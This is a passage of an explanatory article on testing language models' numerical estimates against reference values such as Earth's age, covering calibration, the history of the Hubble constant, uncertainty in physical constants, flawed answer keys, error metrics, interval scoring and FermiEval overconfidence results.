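# Checking language models' numerical estimates against known scientific values

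## What does it mean to check a model's numbers against a known value?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, many of which call for a number. One way to test how far to trust these numbers is to compare some of them with a reference value, which is established independently and has a stated uncertainty. Earth's age is a convenient reference value. Geologists put it at 4.54 billion years, give or take about 1%, based on radioactive decay in meteorites.

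A model's estimate of Earth's age is easy to check because geologists have dated Earth to about 4.5 billion years. But people mostly want numbers that nobody has measured, such as how many patients a planned clinic would see in a year, and these have no reference value. The check on Earth's age therefore serves as evidence of how well the model estimates unmeasured numbers. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the model arrived at its estimate of Earth's age.

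### How a language model produces a number

A model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025) puts the vocabulary of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at around 50,000 tokens, and that of later models at 100,000 or more. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates numbers the same way it generates words. After "Earth's age in billions of years is 4." it might assign a probability of 0.80 to "54", 0.15 to "5" and 0.05 to everything else (the figures are invented). This procedure doesn't require a table or a measurement, although many products now let the model call a search engine or a calculator, and the number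 may then come from there.

The software usually picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token.

Models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model computes each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written, so it can use a half-life from the second line in a division in the fifth, even if that half-life is wrong.

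### Accuracy, repeatability, internal consistency and calibration

When people call a model's numbers reliable they may mean any of four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Accuracy is closeness to the true value. For Earth's age, an estimate of 4.5 billion years is about 1% too low and an estimate of 6 billion is about 32% too high.

Repeatability is agreement between answers to the same question. If a model is asked the Earth's age five times and answers 6.0, 6.0, 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0 billion years, its answers are highly repeatable but all wrong. Answers of 3.1, 4.5, 5.9, 4.2 and 5.0 average the correct 4.54, yet a user who asks only once may well get a poor one. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a study based on exam questions about a method of managing software projects, ran every combination of model and prompt five times.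 The standard deviation of the total score never exceeded 0.583 percentage points, and the study warns against taking such stability for correctness. A stable total also doesn't mean the individual answers were stable, since two runs can each get 90 questions in 100 right and miss different ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, reports both the share of cases that a model gets right on every attempt and the share on which it returns the same verdict every time, right or wrong.

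Repeatability does not automatically improve as models get better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a score that includes repeatability. Their tasks were not numerical estimates, so this finding applies only loosely here, but their reason for measuring reliability separately from accuracy still holds. An accuracy score cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

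A model's estimates are internally consistent when its answers to different questions agree. Suppose a model puts Earth's surface at 510 million square kilometres, the oceans at 361 million and the land at 170 million. The oceans and land add up to 531 million, so at least one of the three figures is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true areas. Answers of 400, 280 and 120 million would be consistent even though all three are far too low.

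Calibration concerns the confidence that comes with an answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) puts it as a question: "When the system is confident, is it correct?" If a calibrated model attaches a confidence of 75% to 200 answers, 150 of them are right. A model that gives 30% confidence for every answer and gets 30 in 100 right is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. Checking calibration takes many questions, so asking only for Earth's age can never show whether a model is calibrated.

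In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured calibration in two ways on a set of short factual questions. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with this frequency in every model, and the two were roughly equal for OpenAI's o1-preview.

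Disagreement between a model's repeated answers is not always a sign of error. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested it as a warning sign for formation energies, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the method flagged 94% of all values and 94% of the correct ones. The model's answers varied whether or not its final value was right. To assess accuracy, a tester needs to compare the answers with something outside the model.

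### Three kinds of check

In a recall check, the tester asks the model directly for the reference value, such as the age of Earth, and compares the answer with 4.54 billion years. This check takes the least effort to run and is the easiest for the model, since the figure appears in a great many texts.

The tester has to make sure that the model's number and the reference value describe the same quantity. Polat and colleagues had this problem with the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a solid. Their database contained calculated band gaps that were 1 to 2 electronvolts below experiment, whereas the models gave experimental values. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values.

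A derivation check has the model calculate the quantity in several steps, and the tester compares the end result with the reference value. In a simplified version for Earth's age, the tester supplies the half-life of uranium-238, 4.47 billion years, and describes a sample that contained no lead at the start and now holds 1.022 atoms of lead-206 (the end product of the decay) for every remaining atom of uranium-238. The model has to turn the half-life into a decay rate, λ = ln 2 / 4.47 = 0.155 per billion years, and then work out the age:

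t = ln(1 + 1.022) / λ = 0.704 / 0.155 ≈ 4.54 billion years

The real calculation uses several meteorites and two uranium isotopes, but the principle is similar. If a model took the base-10 logarithm by mistake, it would get about 2 billion years, and the tester would see that the answer was wrong. Since the tester compares only the end result, they would miss mistakes that cancel each other out.

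A relation check tests whether several of the model's estimates obey an equation, a sum or an ordering that must hold between the true values. For example, Earth must be older than its oldest known mineral grains, zircon crystals from Western Australia that formed at least 4.40 billion years ago, and younger than the oldest solid matter in the solar system, which is 4.57 billion years old. The universe must be older than all of these. If a model's estimate for the age of a star cluster exceeds its estimate for the age of the universe, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The tester can detect this without a reference value for the cluster, but can't tell from the check alone which estimate is wrong.

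### Hubble's universe and the age of the Earth

Astronomers once failed a relation check of this sort, and the episode shows why such checks are worth making, even though a failed one explains little. Hubble's *A Relation Between Distance and Radial Velocity Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae* (1929) reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds roughly proportional to their distance. The constant of proportionality, now written H₀, was 465 ± 50 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) when calculated from 24 individual galaxies, and 513 ± 60 when the same galaxies were combined into nine groups. Hubble adopted a round value of 500.

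This number implies an age. A galaxy at distance d that recedes at speed H₀d has needed a time of d / H₀d = 1/H₀ to get there, whatever d may be, provided its speed has not changed:

1/H₀ = (3.09 × 10¹⁹ km) / (500 km/s) = 6.2 × 10¹⁶ s ≈ 2 billion years

Gravity should have slowed the expansion, which makes the true age even shorter. Kragh (2014), in *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology*, gives 1.2 billion years for the simplest model of a universe with matter. By 1931, radioactive dating already gave Earth an age of 2 to 3 billion years, according to Tully (2023) in *The Hubble Constant*. Trimble (1996), in *H0*, gives a 1940s figure of 3 to 4 billion years for the oldest rocks. Earth cannot be older than the universe, and Hubble acknowledged the conflict, as the American Institute of Physics notes in *Why Hubble's Distances Were Too Small*.

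The conflict did not show which number was wrong, and astronomers looked for the error almost everywhere except in Hubble's value. Georges Lemaître's model included the cosmological constant, an extra term in the equations that could make the calculated age of the universe longer. Edward Milne proposed two separate time scales. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter appears as space expands. Hubble's value of 500 remained the accepted one, although Trimble lists a figure of 290 from Jan Oort in 1931 and an analysis by Alfred Behr in 1951 that implied about 240. Kragh's statement that no one before 1952 thought Hubble's value could be seriously wrong is therefore a little too strong.

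Astronomers had reasons for their confidence. Hubble's results agreed with one another, and a rough treatment of 22 further galaxies gave 530. But all of these distances rested on the same assumption about Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim in a regular rhythm. The slower the rhythm, the brighter the star really is, so an astronomer can time a Cepheid, infer its true brightness and work out its distance from how faint it looks. Baade (1956), in *The Period-Luminosity Relation of the Cepheids*, recalls that a 1939 study of 157 Cepheids confirmed the accepted brightness scale to within its margin of error, and that such confirmations "greatly strengthened the faith" in it. The scale was wrong, and Trimble sums up the lesson with a phrase from the historian Owen Gingerich, "consistent doesn't mean correct." There are two kinds of Cepheid, and Harlow Shapley had joined them into a single relation.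 Trimble explains that Shapley also ignored dust, which dimmed the brighter kind by about as much as the other kind is naturally fainter, so the two errors cancelled.

Walter Baade found the mistake with the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain. If the accepted distance scale had been right, a certain class of variable star in the Andromeda galaxy should have appeared at the limit of the photographic plates, but only stars about four times brighter did. Baade concluded that the Cepheids Hubble had relied on were about four times brighter than assumed. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so the galaxies had to be twice as far away, which halves H₀ and doubles the inferred age of the universe. By Baade's account, the suspicion first arose because the star clusters around Andromeda looked too faint compared with those of our own galaxy. The conflict with Earth's age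 had shown that there was an error, but it took other evidence to identify it.

*The Size of the Universe* (1953), published in Caltech's magazine, reported a revised age for the universe of about 4 billion years. It said this removed the disagreement with the age of Earth, which it gave as 2 to 3.5 billion years. The new figure passed this check only because the accepted age of Earth was too low. Within a few years geologists had dated Earth to 4.55 billion years, which again made it older than the estimated age of the universe. Cosmologists now put the universe's age at about 13.8 billion years, so the 1953 estimate was less than a third of the current figure.

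Hubble's estimate of 500 exceeded every modern value by more than seven times its stated margin of error. *Cracks in the Standard Cosmological Model* (2026) gives 73.50 ± 0.81 from measurements of nearby galaxies and 67.24 ± 0.35 from the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The two values disagree by far more than their margins allow, and cosmologists do not know why. The one-line calculation converts them to ages of 13.3 and 14.5 billion years. Both are much greater than the age of the Earth, so comparing them with it does not help in choosing between them.

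Someone testing a language model is in a similar position, with the added problem that the model has probably seen the reference value in its training text. Polat and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect on physical constants. When they asked the models for molecular formulas, which give the number of atoms of each element in a compound, the error rate rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. Testing only the constants would not have revealed this. What, then, can we infer from a model passing a check against a known value about the numbers that have no reference value?

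## How well are Earth's age and other reference values known?

Any such inference assumes that the reference value is right. Scientists have been wrong about Earth's age by a factor of more than a hundred before, and the history of their corrections helps show how far we can trust the current figure.

### From Kelvin to 4.54 billion years

In the 19th century the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated Earth's age by assuming that it had started out molten and had been cooling ever since. The ground gets warmer with depth, and this increase becomes more gradual as a molten ball cools, so Kelvin could calculate an age from the temperatures in mines. By the end of the century his upper limit was only 20 or 30 million years, according to *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007). The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin objected that Earth might not have started out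 molten. Kelvin's result depended on that assumption, so more careful arithmetic could not have corrected it.

Radioactivity makes it possible to date rocks. For example, the ratio of lead to uranium in a mineral shows how long ago it crystallised. *The age of the Earth in the twentieth century* (Dalrymple, 2001) credits Ernest Rutherford with the first demonstration of radioactive dating, in 1904. But a rock gives only a minimum age for the planet. Plate tectonics has recycled Earth's first rocks, and the oldest that geologists have found, in northwestern Canada, are 4.03 billion years old, according to the US Geological Survey's *Age of the Earth*. As late as 1954, *Getting Older* in Physics Today gave 3.3 billion years as the greatest age indicated by uranium-to-lead ratios in rocks.

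To get past this limit, geologists considered the lead in the planet as a whole. Two isotopes of uranium decay at different speeds into two isotopes of lead, so the mixture of lead isotopes changes predictably over time. Geologists can calculate the planet's age from the present mixture if they know the original one. The British geologist Arthur Holmes calculated an age of 3.35 billion years this way in 1946. As Lewis explains in *A history of birthday surprises for geologists*, no rock on Earth turned out to preserve the original mixture, so geologists took it from meteorites instead. Iron meteorites contain almost no uranium, so their lead has hardly changed since they formed.

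The American geochemist Clair Patterson first calculated a valid age this way in 1953 and published the full argument in *Age of meteorites and the earth* (Patterson, 1956). He measured lead from three stone meteorites and two iron ones. If all five formed at the same time from the same original lead, their isotope ratios should lie on a straight line whose slope gives their age. They did, and the age was 4.55 ± 0.07 billion years. Lead from ocean sediment, which rivers and currents have mixed from a large part of Earth's crust, fell close to the same line, so Patterson concluded that Earth was as old as the meteorites.

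Patterson wrote in his abstract that three independent methods agreed on the age of the meteorites, but the other two gave his lead age less support than this suggests. One used the decay of potassium into argon. Physicists disagreed about what fraction of potassium decays this way, and the Forest City meteorite was dated to either 4.7 or 4.1 billion years depending on the value used. Patterson got the methods to agree by assuming that all stone meteorites had lost a fixed share of their argon. The other method used rubidium, whose half-life was in question. Patterson calculated the half-life from the lead age and pointed out that it was close to the value from minerals on Earth, which geologists had also dated with uranium and lead.

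Later work has supplied the missing support. According to USGS, more than 70 meteorites have been dated radiometrically, and they formed between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years ago. Dalrymple reports that Fouad Tera derived the figure of 4.54 billion years in 1980 from four ancient lead deposits on Earth. It differs from Patterson's figure by 0.2%. USGS puts the uncertainty at less than 1%, while *The Age of the Earth*, a Southern Methodist University page, gives the age as 4.54 ± 0.05 billion years, an uncertainty of 1.1%. The ± 0.05 is best read as "about one percent".

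### Which event does 4.54 billion years date?

Earth formed over tens of millions of years. Dust condensed around the young Sun and clumped into larger bodies, which collided and merged. Metal sank to the centre and became the core. A late collision threw out the material that became the Moon.

These events have different dates. Wikipedia's *Age of Earth* dates the oldest solids in the solar system to 4.5673 billion years ago. The Moon formed 4.527 billion years ago, according to the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) page *How Old is the Earth?*. Lewis reports that the core may have formed as late as 4.5 billion years ago. *The Age of the Earth*, a 1995 paper by Claude Allègre and colleagues, defines Earth's age as the time since it finished growing and its core separated, and makes Earth about 0.1 billion years younger than the most primitive meteorites.

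Scientists don't fully agree on which event the figure of 4.54 billion years dates. Patterson described the age as the time since Earth reached its present mass, and the National Park Service's *Age of the Earth* uses the same definition. USGS says it marks the last time lead isotopes were evenly mixed throughout the inner solar system, which would have been before Earth was complete. Dalrymple left the question open but thought the figure might be closest to the age of the material from which Earth formed. If the Moon's date is right, Earth's age by Patterson's definition is slightly less than 4.54 billion years, because Earth can't have reached its present mass before the collision that formed the Moon.

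For most purposes, the choice of definition for Earth's age makes no difference. Answers of 4.5 and 4.57 billion years are 0.9% below and 0.7% above 4.54 billion, and each of the three values has a definition that supports it. A tester who accepts only 4.54 would be marking people and models on which convention they use. The definition matters when the tester wants more digits. A model that answers 4.567 billion years has probably given the age of the solar system's first solids, and the tester can confirm this only by asking about a specific event.

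### From exact constants to disputed ones

Other reference values range from constants that have no uncertainty at all to one on which the best measurements disagree by 9%.

| Quantity | Current value | Stated uncertainty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 299,792,458 m/s | none | exact by definition |
| Planck constant | 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s | none | exact by definition |
| Electron mass | 9.1093837139 × 10⁻³¹ kg | 3 parts in 10 billion | measured very precisely |
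| Gravitational constant | 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² | 22 parts in a million | measured, but experiments disagree |
| Earth's age | 4.54 billion years | about 1% | depends slightly on the definition |
| Hubble constant | 67.2 or 73.5 km/s per megaparsec | 0.5% or 1.1% | in dispute |

The speed of light is exact because the metre is defined by it. Since 1983 a metre has been the distance that light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a better experiment would change our estimate of how long a metre is, not the numerical value of the speed of light. In 2019 the revised International System of Units also fixed the value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency and now defines the kilogram. The same revision meant that the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, previously exact, now has to be measured, although the old and new values agree to nine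 digits. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on research-level physics, accordingly treats the speed of light and the electron's charge as exact, and takes the Coulomb constant and the electron mass from the 2022 recommendations of CODATA, the international committee that reviews such measurements.

The gravitational constant G is hard to measure because gravity between objects small enough for a laboratory is extremely weak. CODATA's recommended value rests on 16 determinations that disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. Kumar (2026) explains in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* that CODATA dealt with this by multiplying all the uncertainties by 3.9, which was enough to bring every result within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value.

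A new measurement has not settled the value of the gravitational constant. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced the result of a ten-year effort to repeat a French experiment. Its value, 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, is 0.0235% below the French one. It is also below CODATA's recommended value by almost three times CODATA's enlarged uncertainty, not counting NIST's own uncertainty. NIST said in its release that experiments with copper and sapphire masses gave virtually identical results. But in Kumar's analysis, the four results (each material measured in two ways) scatter about 2.9 times as much as their uncertainties imply.

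Even copying the number correctly takes care. NIST's database entry for the same work, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020 rather than 6.67387. It also gives the relative uncertainty as 3 parts in a million, but 0.00020 / 6.67366 is 30 parts in a million. A tester who used the stated relative uncertainty would set the margin ten times too narrow. These discrepancies matter for a test that asks for G to six digits, but not for one that asks for three.

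With the Hubble constant the disagreement reaches the second digit. The figure of 73.50 ± 0.81 from nearby galaxies comes from a large group of specialists who voted on the main methods before calculating anything, as Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, describe. The gap between this figure and the one from the cosmic microwave background is 7.1 times their combined uncertainty:

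(73.50 − 67.24) / √(0.81² + 0.35²) = 6.26 / 0.88 ≈ 7.1

In October 2026 a third method gave a value for the Hubble constant between the other two. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) studied 11 quasars, which are very bright and distant galaxy centres. Each lies behind another galaxy whose gravity bends the quasar's light into several images. When a quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times because their light has taken different routes, and the delays give a distance without using Cepheids. The result was 71.1, with an uncertainty of 2.4 upwards and 2.3 downwards. That is one uncertainty below 73.50 and 1.7 uncertainties above 67.24, so it doesn't rule out either value. Birrer and colleagues also combined it with other measurements that avoid the traditional chain of distance estimates, and the combined result still differed from the microwave background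 value by 2.7 times the uncertainty. A fair test question about the Hubble constant therefore has to name the method or accept both values.

### Stated uncertainties are often too small

The trouble with G is part of a pattern. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012, first published in 1986) compared past measurements and recommended values with later, better ones. The later values fell outside the earlier uncertainty ranges considerably more often than they would have if scientists had judged their errors correctly. A range of one standard uncertainty on either side should contain the true value about 68% of the time, and a range of two about 95%. For example, in 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light, which is too low by four times the stated uncertainty.

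One reason is that a laboratory often estimates its error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions, as Youden pointed out in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961). Such a series shows how much the results scatter, but it can't reveal a badly calibrated instrument that shifts all of them by the same amount.

In Kumar's figures for G, the 16 determinations scatter about 3.5 times as much as their stated uncertainties imply. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range of plus or minus one stated uncertainty covers only 1/3.5 = 0.29 standard deviations on each side, so it contains the true value about 22% of the time instead of 68%.

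Scientists may also unconsciously steer their results towards the answer they expect. Stephan Schlamminger, who led the NIST experiment, worried about doing this with the French value, so he asked a colleague to shift the data by a secret number. He opened an envelope containing the number at a conference in July 2024. Without such precautions, agreement between a new measurement and an old one is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new one is not entirely independent.

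Testers can treat the reference value as a good estimate and, if the test demands close agreement, allow for an error two or three times the stated one. For Earth's age of 4.54 billion years, tripling the uncertainty gives a range of 4.39 to 4.69 billion, so an answer of 4.5 billion still passes and an answer of 6 billion fails. The ages of the oldest zircons and the solar system's first solids also set limits on Earth's age, but they are not fully independent checks, because all three dates rely on the half-lives of uranium and an error in those would shift them all.

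### Wrong answer keys

Most reference answers in tests of AI systems have not had the decades of scrutiny that physical constants have had. They may come from a single person who worked the problem out once. When a model's answer differs from such a reference answer, either may be wrong.

In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues had to correct the answer key for their own test of language models. The test had 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with numerical answers that a model couldn't easily guess. Most of the problems would take a leading specialist up to a day. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with access to the web and other tools, solved 49 of them. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the key, and each mismatch lowered the score by two percentage points. The researchers went back to the experts who had written those problems,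 and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions. No model solved the remaining problem, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six widely used physics tests and sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. In 194 cases (63%), the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95, the grader marked a correct answer wrong. Only 19 (6%) were mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. A magnetism problem did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

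The auditors discarded 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, as flawed. After this, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that part of this rise may come from the change in the set of questions, but they add that the model had often solved the discarded questions correctly.

A mismatch is more likely to be an error in the key when the model is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that the key is wrong on 5 questions in 100 and that the model answers those 5 correctly. A weak model that gets 40 of the other 95 wrong produces 45 mismatches, 40 of which are its own errors. A strong model that gets only 2 of the 95 wrong produces 7 mismatches, 5 of which are errors in the key. An answer of 6 billion years for Earth's age is almost certainly the model's mistake, because so many laboratories have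 checked the reference value. When a strong model disagrees with the key on a new problem, the tester should check the key before marking the answer wrong.

Checking only answers that don't match the key creates its own bias. In four of the six tests, the auditors reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Such a review can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers that match a wrong key. These matches can occur when the model and the key's writer make the same mistake or take the number from the same faulty source. A tester can look for them by also checking a random sample of the answers that matched.

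## When does an estimate count as agreeing with the reference value?

A model may correctly give Earth's age as 4.5, 4.54 or 4.6 billion years, so even with a correct reference value, the tester needs a measure of error and a limit on how much error to accept.

### Relative error, log error and normalised difference

Relative error is the difference between the estimate and the reference value, as a share of the reference value:

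relative error = (estimate − reference) / reference

If the reference value is 4.54 billion years, an estimate of 5 billion years has a relative error of 0.46 / 4.54 = 0.101, so it is 10.1% too high. Relative error is easy to understand, but it treats overestimates and underestimates differently. An estimate ten times too high has a relative error of +900%, while one ten times too low has a relative error of −90%. An estimate a thousand times too low has a relative error of −99.9%, so it looks almost no worse than the one ten times too low.

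Log error avoids this problem:

log error = log₁₀(estimate / reference)

The base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the reference value is 1 for an estimate ten times too high, −1 for one ten times too low and −3 for one a thousand times too low. It is 0.30 for an estimate that is double the reference value and −0.30 for one that is half of it.

Neither measure takes into account how precisely anyone knows the two numbers. The normalised difference, z, does:

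z = (estimate − reference) / √(u_model² + u_ref²)

Here u_model and u_ref are the standard uncertainties of the estimate and the reference value, and the formula assumes that their errors are independent. Laboratories call z the zeta score and use it in proficiency tests, where many laboratories measure the same sample. According to Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, a score is by convention acceptable if its absolute value is at most 2, a warning if it is between 2 and 3, and unacceptable if it is 3 or more.

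The table shows all three measures for four possible answers, using 4.54 ± 0.05 billion years as the reference value. The first z column treats the model's answer as exact (u_model = 0), and the second assumes the model added "give or take 0.5 billion".

| Answer (billion years) | Relative error | Log error | z, answer taken as exact | z, answer ± 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.9% | −0.004 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
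| 4.6 | +1.3% | +0.006 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | +10.1% | +0.042 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 45 | +891% | +0.996 | 809 | 81 |

The answer of 5 billion years fails badly if the model presents it as exact, but passes with an uncertainty of 0.5 billion, which is reasonable because "5 billion, give or take half a billion" doesn't contradict the geologists. But an answer can also pass when it is too vague to be useful. For example, 45 ± 25 billion years has a z of 1.6. NIST's *ISO 13528 ZETA SCORE* notes that organisers may use this score when they have an effective way to validate the laboratories' own uncertainties. Someone testing a language model likewise has to check its stated uncertainties before relying on z.

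The tester also needs to know what the "±" in the reference value means. Laboratories often report an expanded uncertainty, which is commonly twice the standard uncertainty. If the 0.05 were an expanded uncertainty, u_ref would be 0.025, and the z of a bare 4.6 would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, a value that counts as a warning.

### Choosing a tolerance

The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old. With a tolerance of 1%, an answer of 4.5 billion years passes and 4.6 billion fails. With 2%, both pass. An answer of 5 billion narrowly fails at 10% but passes if the tester accepts anything within a factor of two. Even 45 billion passes if the tolerance is a factor of ten, because it is about 9.9 times the reference value.

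*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of Wei and colleagues' set of short factual questions, dropped a rule that an answer had to match the reference answer to the last significant figure. Under that rule, 8,333 was wrong for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The revised version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, a margin of 1%, so 8,333 is now correct. The old rule would also reject 4.5 billion years for Earth's age if the reference answer were 4.54 billion.

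Wide tolerances make sense for Fermi problems, questions whose answers people can only estimate, usually by multiplying several rough quantities. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 900 of them. One asks how much water a school uses in a week, and the reference answer is 65,016 litres, which is 7 days times 18 litres per student per day times 516 students. If the consumption per student and the number of students could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 16,000 to 260,000 litres. Requiring agreement within 1% would mostly test whether the model made the same guesses as the person who wrote the reference answer.

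For Earth's age, 4.54 billion years, a tolerance of a factor of ten is far too lenient. It accepts any estimate from 0.454 to 45.4 billion years, including ages three times that of the universe. Comparing the nearest powers of ten, a common alternative, is no better. On a logarithmic scale, 4.54 billion and 30 billion both round to 10¹⁰, so an estimate of 30 billion passes. An estimate of 3 billion rounds to 10⁹ and fails, although it is much closer to the true value.

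A sensible tolerance is at least as wide as the uncertainty of the reference value and no wider than the user's purpose allows. When the purpose doesn't suggest a number, the tester can compare the model's accuracy with that of another method. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this with statistics such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of medical conditions. On the health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, came closer to the true value than a random sample of five people 74% of the time. Against samples of 30 people, it was closer only 38% of the time. Such an estimate could be useful if the user could otherwise ask only five people, but not if the user can easily survey 30.

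### Coverage and the Winkler score

A model can also state its uncertainty as an interval, such as "I am 90% sure that Earth is between 4.4 and 4.7 billion years old". Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value. A calibrated model's 90% intervals have a coverage of about 90%, and lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A model could give absurdly wide intervals for 180 questions and absurd ones that are certain to miss for the other 20, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. The Winkler interval score therefore penalises both width and misses. For an interval from L to U with a stated confidence of 1 − α, it is

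score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1, so the score multiplies the distance by 20. At 99% confidence, the multiplier is 200.

| Interval for Earth's age (billion years) | Width | Distance from 4.54 | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
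| 4.4 to 4.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The interval from 4.6 to 4.7 narrowly misses the reference value. At 90% confidence it still scores better than the wide interval from 1 to 10, but at 99% it scores worse, because 99% intervals should rarely miss.

Because of the factor 2/α, a model gets its best expected score by giving an interval that matches its actual uncertainty. If the model raises U by a small amount d, the width always grows by d, but the penalty for missing falls by (2/α) × d whenever the true value lies above U. These two changes balance on average when the probability that the true value lies above U is α/2, or 5% for a 90% interval. By the same argument, the probability that it lies below L should also be 5%.

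When a test mixes quantities of very different sizes, testers apply the formula to the logarithms of L, U and the true value so that the largest quantities don't dominate the average score.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage on Fermi problems. Its test, FermiEval, has 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, split evenly between training and testing. One question is about the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour, and the reference answer is 10³ newtons. The models had to give both ends of each interval as whole powers of ten.

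The main experiment used three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of xAI's Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the reference answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level.

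Some of the misses may be errors in the key. FermiEval's reference answer for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 10¹³. The state has an area of about 1.19 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny is 1.905 centimetres across, so a square grid of pennies would need

(1.19 × 10¹¹) / (0.01905²) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴

This is 33 times the reference answer, and a model that correctly answered "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" would count as a miss. We can't tell from one bad question how common such errors are, but the 65% coverage figure is probably a little too low.

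Epstein and colleagues propose a hypothesis, the perception tunnel, to explain the overconfidence. In this hypothesis, a model has inferred a full probability distribution for the answer, but it uses only a slice of it for each response and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, an interval with a stated confidence of 1 − α would cover only (1 − α) × β. With β = 0.65, the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals would cover 58%, 62% and 64%.

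GPT-4o mini achieved roughly these figures, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because coverage would be just as flat if the model wrote much the same interval whatever percentage the tester asked for. A more distinctive prediction of the hypothesis is that the slice should fall in a different place each time, so a tester could ask the same question many times and recover the full distribution from the spread of the intervals. Epstein and colleagues proved that this would work if their assumptions held, but they reported no experiment that tried it.

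GPT-4o mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its written intervals. Building intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to different exponents raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three confidence levels. This fits the idea that written intervals leave something out, but it doesn't show that a tunnel is the reason.

### Correcting intervals with conformal prediction

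Whatever the cause of the overconfidence, a tester can correct for it by measuring how far a model's intervals usually miss and widening new ones accordingly. This method is called conformal prediction. The version in FermiEval works as follows:

1. The tester takes n calibration questions with known answers and has the model give an interval for each.
2. For each question, the tester calculates how far the true value y lies outside the interval, s = max(L − y, y − U). This number is negative if y is well inside. In FermiEval the unit is one power of ten.
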